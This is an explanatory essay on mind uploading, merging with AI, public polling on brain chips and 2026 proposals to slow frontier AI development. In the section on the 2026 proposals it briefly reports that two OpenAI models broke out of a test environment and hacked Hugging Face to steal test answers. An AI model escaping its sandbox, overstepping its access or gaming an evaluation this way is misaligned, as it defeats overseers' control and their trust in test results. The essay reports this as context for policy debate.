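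| A person is | Copy made during sleep | Brain destroyed during copying | Neurons replaced one by one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A living brain | Only the original is Dave | Dave dies | Dave dies |
| A pattern of mind | Both have a claim | Dave survives | Dave survives |
| Whoever continues the person most closely | Only the original is Dave | Dave survives | Dave survives |
| A pattern that follows an unbroken path through space | Only the original is Dave | Dave dies | Dave probably survives |

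The closest-continuer theory gives the most convenient answers, but it oddly implies that whether the computer contains Dave depends on what happens to his brain in another room. If the scanner fails to destroy the brain, the same computer contains someone else.

Chalmers thinks the optimist's best reply comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that identity is not what matters in survival. If surgeons could put the two halves of a brain into two bodies, the original person would carry on in both, although two people can't be identical to one. BioDave and DigiDave might both continue Dave's life in this way. Chalmers thinks the pessimist's best reply is that the intermediate stages matter. A ship whose crew replaces every plank over the years is still the same ship, but a duplicate built from scratch is a new one.

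In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, which Chalmers cites, 38 per cent thought or leaned towards thinking that a person would survive a machine that destroyed the body and built a duplicate from new matter, and 31 per cent thought the person would die. The survey had no question about uploading. Chalmers leans towards optimism about uploading, but would hesitate to let anyone destroy his brain. He would be happy to upload gradually, though that method is further from existing than slicing.

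### Schneider's warning

In her Nautilus essay, the philosopher Susan Schneider warns that people who enhance themselves may end their lives without knowing it. She illustrates the danger with Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, in which Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to move his mind into an android. He expects to wake up cured, but after the scan he is still in his original body with the tumour, while the android has his memories and legal identity.

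If a person were only a pattern, Jake and the android would both be Jake, which Schneider considers absurd. She suggests that a person must also follow a continuous path through space and time. Jake walked into the laboratory and out again, while the android's mind appeared in a different place. She argues that this condition means no one could survive by uploading.

Chalmers had already replied to a similar argument by Schneider and Joseph Corabi. He argued that a university can move to another town by decree without passing through the places in between, and so can a database. These examples show that some objects can move this way, but a university's identity is largely a matter of convention, and Chalmers himself suspects that personal survival depends on more than convention. His reply about gradual uploading is better. The devices stay connected to the remaining neurons throughout,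 so a finished copy never suddenly appears somewhere else.

Schneider's other concern is that after too many changes, whoever remains may no longer be the same person. This applies even if the changes are gradual, and it fits Kurzweil's plan better than the copying cases do. The argument from gradual replacement assumes that each new part does exactly what the old part did, whereas Kurzweil wants the new parts to do far more. If a person is a pattern, a millionfold addition changes the pattern enormously. Chalmers thinks a person could survive even this if each stage were psychologically continuous with the one before. Children do grow into very different adults. But a two-year-old's wishes have almost no influence on the adult, and if someone agreed to merge to protect what they care about now, those concerns might have just as little influence afterward.

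Adding artificial layers while keeping the brain is safer than uploading, because on the biological view the person survives for as long as the brain does. But if the artificial part had a million times the brain's capacity, friends might notice no difference when the brain died. On the pattern view, the person would have lost only a tiny part of their mind, while on the biological view they would be dead, even though the artificial part would still use their name.

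### Agar's bet

The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks people can decide against uploading without solving any of these puzzles. He calls his argument Searle's Wager, after Pascal's argument for betting that God exists. Someone who uploads and destroys their brain gains a great deal if Kurzweil is right about machine consciousness, but dies if Searle is right. Someone who refuses lives either way and can still have enhancements that leave the brain intact. Agar argues that even a person who is 80 per cent sure of Kurzweil's view should refuse.

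Let p be the chance that uploading is death, B the value of the life someone would have without it, and U the value of life as an upload. A person who simply maximises expected value should upload if

(1 − p)·U > B.

With p at 20 per cent, U needs to be only 1.25 times B, which seems a small gain for a mind millions of times more powerful. Agar replies that people don't value gains in proportion to their size. Most would prefer a one-in-ten chance of $1 million to a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, although the expected winnings are the same. Modest enhancements would already let people live longer, learn languages easily and escape disease. Radical enhancement might take away things they value, such as the wish to look after their children.

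Doubt about whether an upload would be the same person strengthens his case. Suppose an upload has an 80 per cent chance of being conscious and, if conscious, a 55 per cent chance of being the same person. The second figure is roughly the share among surveyed philosophers who took a side. The chance of survival is then 44 per cent, so life as an upload would have to be about 2.3 times as valuable as life without uploading to justify the risk.

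Neil Levy, in *Searle's Wager*, objects to Agar's claim that any chance of death above zero is enough reason to refuse mind-uploading. According to a summary by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, Levy argues that the same rule would forbid crossing the road and the brain implants that Agar accepts. *Is mind-uploading existentially risky? (Part Three)* (2014) recounts that Agar conceded that the size of the risk matters but argued that it is large enough. Reasonable people disagree about machine consciousness. Few would stake their lives on a philosophical theory for a small reward, which is sensible, but the reward for uploading might not be small.

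Agar also assumes that people will have a safe alternative to uploading, because he expects medicine to extend biological life by centuries before uploading becomes possible. He admits that the terminally ill might reasonably take the risk. Without such medicine, that exception would cover nearly everyone who gets old. Kurzweil will be 97 in 2045 if he is still alive. If someone with two years left could live a hundred as an upload, a procedure with a 90 per cent chance of killing them would still give them ten more years on average.

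Refusing to upload might also be dangerous for healthy people. Agar sees little chance of a stable peace between biological humans and uploads whose power keeps growing. If he is right, B falls as more people upload, which makes his bet worse for those who refuse.

### Would universal merger be extinction?

If everyone merged with AI and survived, humanity might still be extinct, depending on how extinction is defined. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses the strict biological sense, in which humans are extinct when no living members of *Homo sapiens* remain. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) leaves open whether humanity would be extinct if only digital emulations of people were still running.

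The philosopher Émile Torres thinks this ambiguity hides a deep disagreement. Torres (2025) explains in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* that many futurists count any successors as human, even entirely artificial ones. Two people can therefore both oppose "human extinction" while one wants to preserve *Homo sapiens* and the other wants to replace it.

| Humanity means | Everyone adds AI but keeps a living brain | Everyone uploads | Only machines that were never people remain |
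|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens* | Survives | Extinct | Extinct |
| Human minds, whatever they run on | Survives | Survives if uploads are conscious | Extinct |
| Any civilisation that humans started | Survives | Survives | Survives |

*The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026) distinguishes technologies that enhance people as humans, such as pacemakers, from those that would turn them into "digital posthumans", a new species. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* similarly argues that Altman's plan to avoid extinction by merging with AI would itself be extinction. That argument is right about uploading if humanity means *Homo sapiens*, but wrong about implants, because they don't change anyone's genes and two parents with implants would still have an ordinary human baby.

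Kurzweil defines humanity by what it does. In 2005 he wrote that what will remain unequivocally human is that "our species inherently seeks to extend its physical and mental reach" beyond its limits. In Fortune in November 2026 he went further: "We expand how we think. That's the definition of humans." But a trait can be typical of a species without being enough to make something a member of it. Beavers build dams, but a robot that built dams would not be a beaver. On Kurzweil's definition, even a machine that had killed everyone and was spreading through the galaxy might count as human.

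The biological definition is clearer, but it doesn't show why losing the species would be bad. If people slowly evolved into something else over a million years, *Homo sapiens* would disappear without anyone suffering a loss. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, and holds that only the process can be bad, through suffering or involuntary early death. On that view, a universal merger that was painless, freely chosen and survivable would be extinction but not a tragedy, which puts Torres in an awkward position.

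Torres can still object, since they expect billionaires to keep uploading for themselves, and people who are pushed into merging haven't chosen it freely. Consent is also a problem if uploading kills people who believe they will survive it. They would have agreed only to a new life, so universal uploading would cause billions of involuntary deaths that nobody noticed.

*Homo sapiens* would also survive if enough people refused to merge with AI. Torres quotes Kurzweil's remark that those who don't upgrade "won't be around for very long to influence the debate", and takes it to mean that people must become posthuman or die out. It could also mean only that unenhanced people will go on dying of old age, in which case the species would last as long as some of their descendants kept refusing too. Torres cites estimates that a lasting human population needs between 150 and 40,000 people. Even 40,000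 is only one in 200,000 of the people alive today, though the merged majority would have to leave them alone.

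## Surveys and public positions on enhancing people or slowing AI

People could narrow the gap between themselves and AI by enhancing their brains or by slowing AI development. Most Americans tell pollsters that they would not want a brain chip and that superintelligence should wait until scientists agree it is safe. The heads of the leading AI companies now ask for limits too, but Congress had passed no law imposing them by early December 2026.

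### Brain chips for healthy people

The main surveys on enhancement are American. Pew Research Center's *Public opinion on the future use of brain implants* (2016) asked about a small computer chip that surgeons might one day put into healthy people's brains, "giving people a much improved ability to concentrate and process information". About a third of the 4,726 adults surveyed (UPI, 2016) said they would want one. In November 2021, Pew asked 10,260 adults a similar question, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Public remains wary about brain chips, other biotechnology*. Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* reports that only a fifth wanted a chip that would let them process information better.

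| | 2016 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Would want the chip | 32% | 20% |
| Would not want it | 66% | 78% |
| It meddles with nature and crosses a line | 51% | 63% |
| It is no different from other ways of bettering ourselves | 46% | 35% |

The samples are far too large for chance to explain the fall, but the change in wording might explain it. In 2016 Pew asked about a "much improved" mind and mentioned concentration, which many people would like more of, while the chip it asked about in 2021 sounds less useful.

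The answers are also old. Pew Research Center collected them in 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, so few respondents can have been thinking about keeping up with machines. Pew's *Computer chips in human brains* still relied on these figures in February 2024, days after Neuralink's first human implant.

People support brain implants much more for medicine than for enhancement. In 2021, 77 per cent favoured using them to help paralysed people move, and 64 per cent favoured using them to treat mental decline in old age. Only 25 per cent favoured using them to search the internet by thought, the surveyed use closest to Kurzweil's link to the cloud, and 42 per cent opposed it. Kathleen Miles, an editor at Noema magazine, reports that the neuroscientist Christof Koch and the psychologist Gary Marcus expect brain implants to spread from medical use to enhancement, like breast implants, which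 surgeons developed for cancer patients and now mostly sell to healthy women.

Reports can easily overstate the support found in these surveys. Pew found that 59 per cent of Americans thought an off switch would make widespread use of brain chips "more acceptable". *Most people say they're cool with having chips implanted in their brains* (Vanian, 2022) reported this as six in ten Americans saying they would consider a chip they could turn off. But someone who hates the idea could give Pew that answer and still refuse a chip.

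### What people might do if others had chips

Pew also found that 60 per cent of respondents thought most people would feel pressure to get a chip if chips became widespread. It did not ask whether respondents would give in to that pressure themselves, though the answer would matter more than how many want a chip today.

A simple model shows how much it matters. Suppose 20 per cent of people want a chip whatever others do. A further share c would get one once enough other people had, and the number they would need to see varies evenly from hardly anyone to nearly everyone. The rest always refuse. The share of people with chips, x, then rises until

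x = 0.2 + c·x, which gives x = 0.2/(1 − c).

If nobody responds to pressure, uptake stays at 20 per cent. It reaches 40 per cent if half the population responds, and 67 per cent if 70 per cent do. If all 80 per cent who don't want a chip would eventually give in (c = 0.8), everyone ends up with one. Pew would have found the same 20 per cent wanting a chip in each of these populations.

People could end up with brain chips that hardly anyone likes. If a chip mostly helps its owner beat other applicants for a job, it is worth having both to get ahead of people without one and to keep up with people who have one. Once everyone has a chip, they have all had brain surgery for no advantage over one another. So the 56 per cent of Americans who told Pew that widespread chips would be bad for society might get them anyway. Their answer is better evidence of how they would vote on a ban than of whether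 they would get a chip. Some US states have already forbidden employers to require implants, which removes one source of pressure to get them.

Fewer people might also get a chip than say they would. Survey respondents are considering a chip that works and is available, but a real one needs an operation and might fail. Even among American adults who could benefit from a cochlear implant, only a minority have one.

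### Joy and Kurzweil on giving up technologies

Bill Joy, a cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the best-known early case for restraint. He began to worry after meeting Kurzweil in 1998. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay for Wired (2000), he argued that the products of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could copy themselves, and that knowledge alone might be enough to use them for mass destruction, whereas a nuclear weapon also requires uranium or plutonium. He thought an intelligent robot might be possible by 2030, and that a robot species that made improved copies of itself would then be only a small step away.

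Joy considered escaping into space, but this would leave most people behind. He also considered building defences, but thought they would be at least as dangerous as the technologies. His remaining option was "relinquishment", which meant not developing the most dangerous technologies and limiting "our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

Joy's hopeful precedent was biological weapons. The United States gave them up on its own, because they were hard to invent but would be easy for terrorists to copy, and an international ban followed in 1972. The precedent is weaker than Joy suggested, because the Soviet Union signed the ban and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme for years, and the treaty had no inspectors to find it. Joy accepted that checking compliance would be difficult, especially where forbidden work looks like legitimate work. This is a serious problem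 for AI, since a company can use the same chips and much the same methods to build a medical assistant or a superintelligence.

In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) agreed with Joy about the dangers, some of which he had pointed out to Joy, but disagreed about how much technology to give up. He thought abandoning a whole field, such as nanotechnology, would deny treatment to the sick and be "economic suicide" for any country that tried it. He also thought it would drive the research underground, where the least responsible people would be the only experts. He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment. For example, engineers might agree never to build a machine that can reproduce in the wild, or might design nanobots that must fetch their copying instructions from a secure central server.

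The argument that bans drive technology underground is strongest for technology that is cheap and easy to hide. A small laboratory can work on viruses, but training a leading AI model in 2026 takes enormous data centres and chips that only a few companies can make. A rule covering only the largest training runs would be fairly fine-grained by Kurzweil's standard, because it would leave most AI research alone. His reply to Joy is therefore a good argument against banning AI but a much weaker one against limiting the most powerful systems.

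### The 2025 statement against superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, has a narrower target than Joy's. Its statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the statement's launch on 22 October 2025. The signatories included Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. The AI Safety Newsletter soon reported more than 50,000 signatories.

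The institute published a poll of Americans with the statement. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, by Hardin (2026), reports that 64 per cent thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73 per cent supported robust regulation, and only 5 per cent supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded from the last figure that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That doesn't follow, because someone can reject unregulated development and still want their country to win a regulated race. The 64 per cent figure measures opposition to a race more directly, though a campaign group published it.

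Other polls show how easily people can agree with a general proposal. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 per cent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74 per cent distrusted the leaders of AI companies. "Guardrails" could mean anything from a warning label to the ban on superintelligence that Senator Bernie Sanders wants. A more useful poll would ask about trade-offs, such as whether people would still want to wait if China didn't, or if waiting delayed a cancer treatment by ten years.

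The statement also doesn't specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, says it is just a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense. But it could become a permanent ban if a determined minority of scientists were never satisfied. It would also need a rule that applies before training starts, because a company may not know a model is superintelligent until it has built it.

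### The 2026 proposals

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. A week later, employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

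The copy of the first day's list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Comments quoted in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* show that the signatories wanted different things. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because a plan would be better than panic in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, would prefer the companies to design the tools voluntarily before the government steps in. The letter is good evidence that many insiders want a way to slow AI, but they might never agree on when to use it.

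Mark Zuckerberg of Meta took nearly the opposite position on the same day. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), he argued that giving everyone a "personal superintelligence" would prevent a few companies and governments from controlling the future.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI development to slow down, and the four biggest AI companies endorsed the idea within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the companies, and would set speed limits on AI that improves itself. He still rejects a pause because he thinks it is infeasible, would give up great benefits and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

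*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes the speed limit, the most specific part, as a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a new model to develop the next one. By Ord's proof, a minimum time between generations rules out a true singularity, but progress could still be very fast. The five generations in his three-millionfold example would involve only 10 to 15 months of waiting. The wait would help mainly if people used it to test each model and the government could stop the next one, a power that Amodei also proposes.

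*Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic will hold each new model back for 14 days before using it to improve others. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment.

OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit on the same day as Amodei. *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman wrote with his OpenAI cofounder Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Altman repeated the idea on a podcast released on 6 December. The journalist Tom Sanders (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that Altman thinks governments should set the limit so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future".

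This addresses the worry about being left behind more directly than any speed limit, since it would restrict the gap itself, but it is much harder to define. AI is already ahead of the experts in parts of mathematics but not in ordinary office work, so a limit based on its best subject would come too late, and one based on its worst would do little. The education writer Stephen Downes (2026), commenting on the proposal, notes that OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. He thinks its "evolving limits" amount to no limits at all. That may be too harsh, but the proposal needs a number before anyone could enforce it.

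### Who gains from the rules

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect big companies from small competitors. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that audits and evaluators are fixed costs. If an audit cost $5 million, it would add half a per cent to the cost of a $1 billion model but 50 per cent to the cost of a $10 million one. A law that exempted smaller models would mostly solve this problem but would leave a gap, because people can download some small models and remove their safeguards.

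Amodei had answered a similar charge in August, saying that it depends on what the regulation consists of and that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down the leading companies (Fortune, 2026). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also distrusts Amodei, but agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and objects to letting the industry police itself.

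A company's interest in a rule is a good reason to check whom the rule would burden, but the rule may still be a good one. Amodei's waiting period would delay Anthropic's own best models, which is a real disadvantage for the company. But if every company has to wait equally long, the one that is ahead tends to stay ahead.

When Amodei first called for a slowdown, Sacks also replied more bluntly, telling the companies to go ahead and slow down, since they are the frontier, according to Saunders (2026) in *AIPolitics 29*. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, likewise said that the companies were responsible for safety, and opposed a moratorium partly because of China. But a company that slows down alone may lose its customers to a less careful one. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this problem to the puzzle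 in which two prisoners each betray the other although both would be better off staying silent.

### Competition between states

Whether countries face a prisoner's dilemma depends on how dangerous they think the race is. Suppose winning is worth 100 to a country, losing is worth 10, and slowing down together is worth 60 to each side. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so racing is worth 55 on average. Let d be the chance that a race ends with nobody in control of the AI, an outcome worth 0 to both.

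| | The rival slows down | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 60 | 10·(1 − d) |
| Race | 100·(1 − d) | 55·(1 − d) |

A country whose rival is racing always does better by racing too. If the rival slows down, racing is better only when d is below 40 per cent. Below that figure, both sides would want to cheat on an agreement, so the agreement would need penalties as well as inspections. Above it, neither side would want to cheat as long as it could see that the other was complying.

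The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why people who disagree about the danger of AI also disagree about whether a treaty could work. They also illustrate why the employees ask for tools first in their letter. Without a way to check on a rival, even a government that is terrified of the race has to assume its rival is still racing. Some of the experts Nolan consulted are thinking of nuclear arms control, in which inspectors and satellites can count missiles. Counting data centres is feasible too, but seeing what the computers inside are doing is much harder.

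### Enhancing people first

Some people would stop work on superintelligence until humans have become more intelligent. Yudkowsky wants an international halt and has argued for using the time to enhance people. He doubts that today's researchers can make a superintelligence safe, but thinks much more intelligent ones might. Chalmers similarly prefers enhancing or emulating human brains before building other kinds of superintelligence.

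Altman has suggested something much milder. He said on the podcast that his limit need not last forever "because I think people will get smarter", and he had earlier written that limits could rise "as human capabilities grow". How much such a limit would restrain AI depends on what counts as a human capability. If it includes what people can do with AI, every better model raises the limit for the next one, so the limit restrains nothing. If it means what people can do with their own brains, the limit will hardly move until enhancement works.

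Yudkowsky's version might need only a few thousand enhanced researchers, so it hardly matters that four in five Americans don't want a brain chip. Time is a much bigger problem, because no existing method would enhance the adults who now do the research, and a halt to AI development that relied on genetic enhancement would have to last at least two decades.

If the price-performance of AI chips kept growing at 49 per cent a year, a dollar would buy nearly 3,000 times as much computing after 20 years. Thousands of organisations could then afford a project that only a few companies can afford today, and Kurzweil's warning about underground research would apply to AI after all. Governments would have to restrict chips as well as training. Narrow AI tools for neuroscience, which the 2025 statement would allow, could shorten the wait.

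More intelligent people might also build AI faster. A halt would therefore have to apply to enhanced researchers until they had solved the safety problem, and unenhanced officials would have to judge whether they had. In Pew's survey, only 24 per cent of respondents thought that widespread brain chips would improve people's decisions, while 31 per cent thought decisions would get worse.
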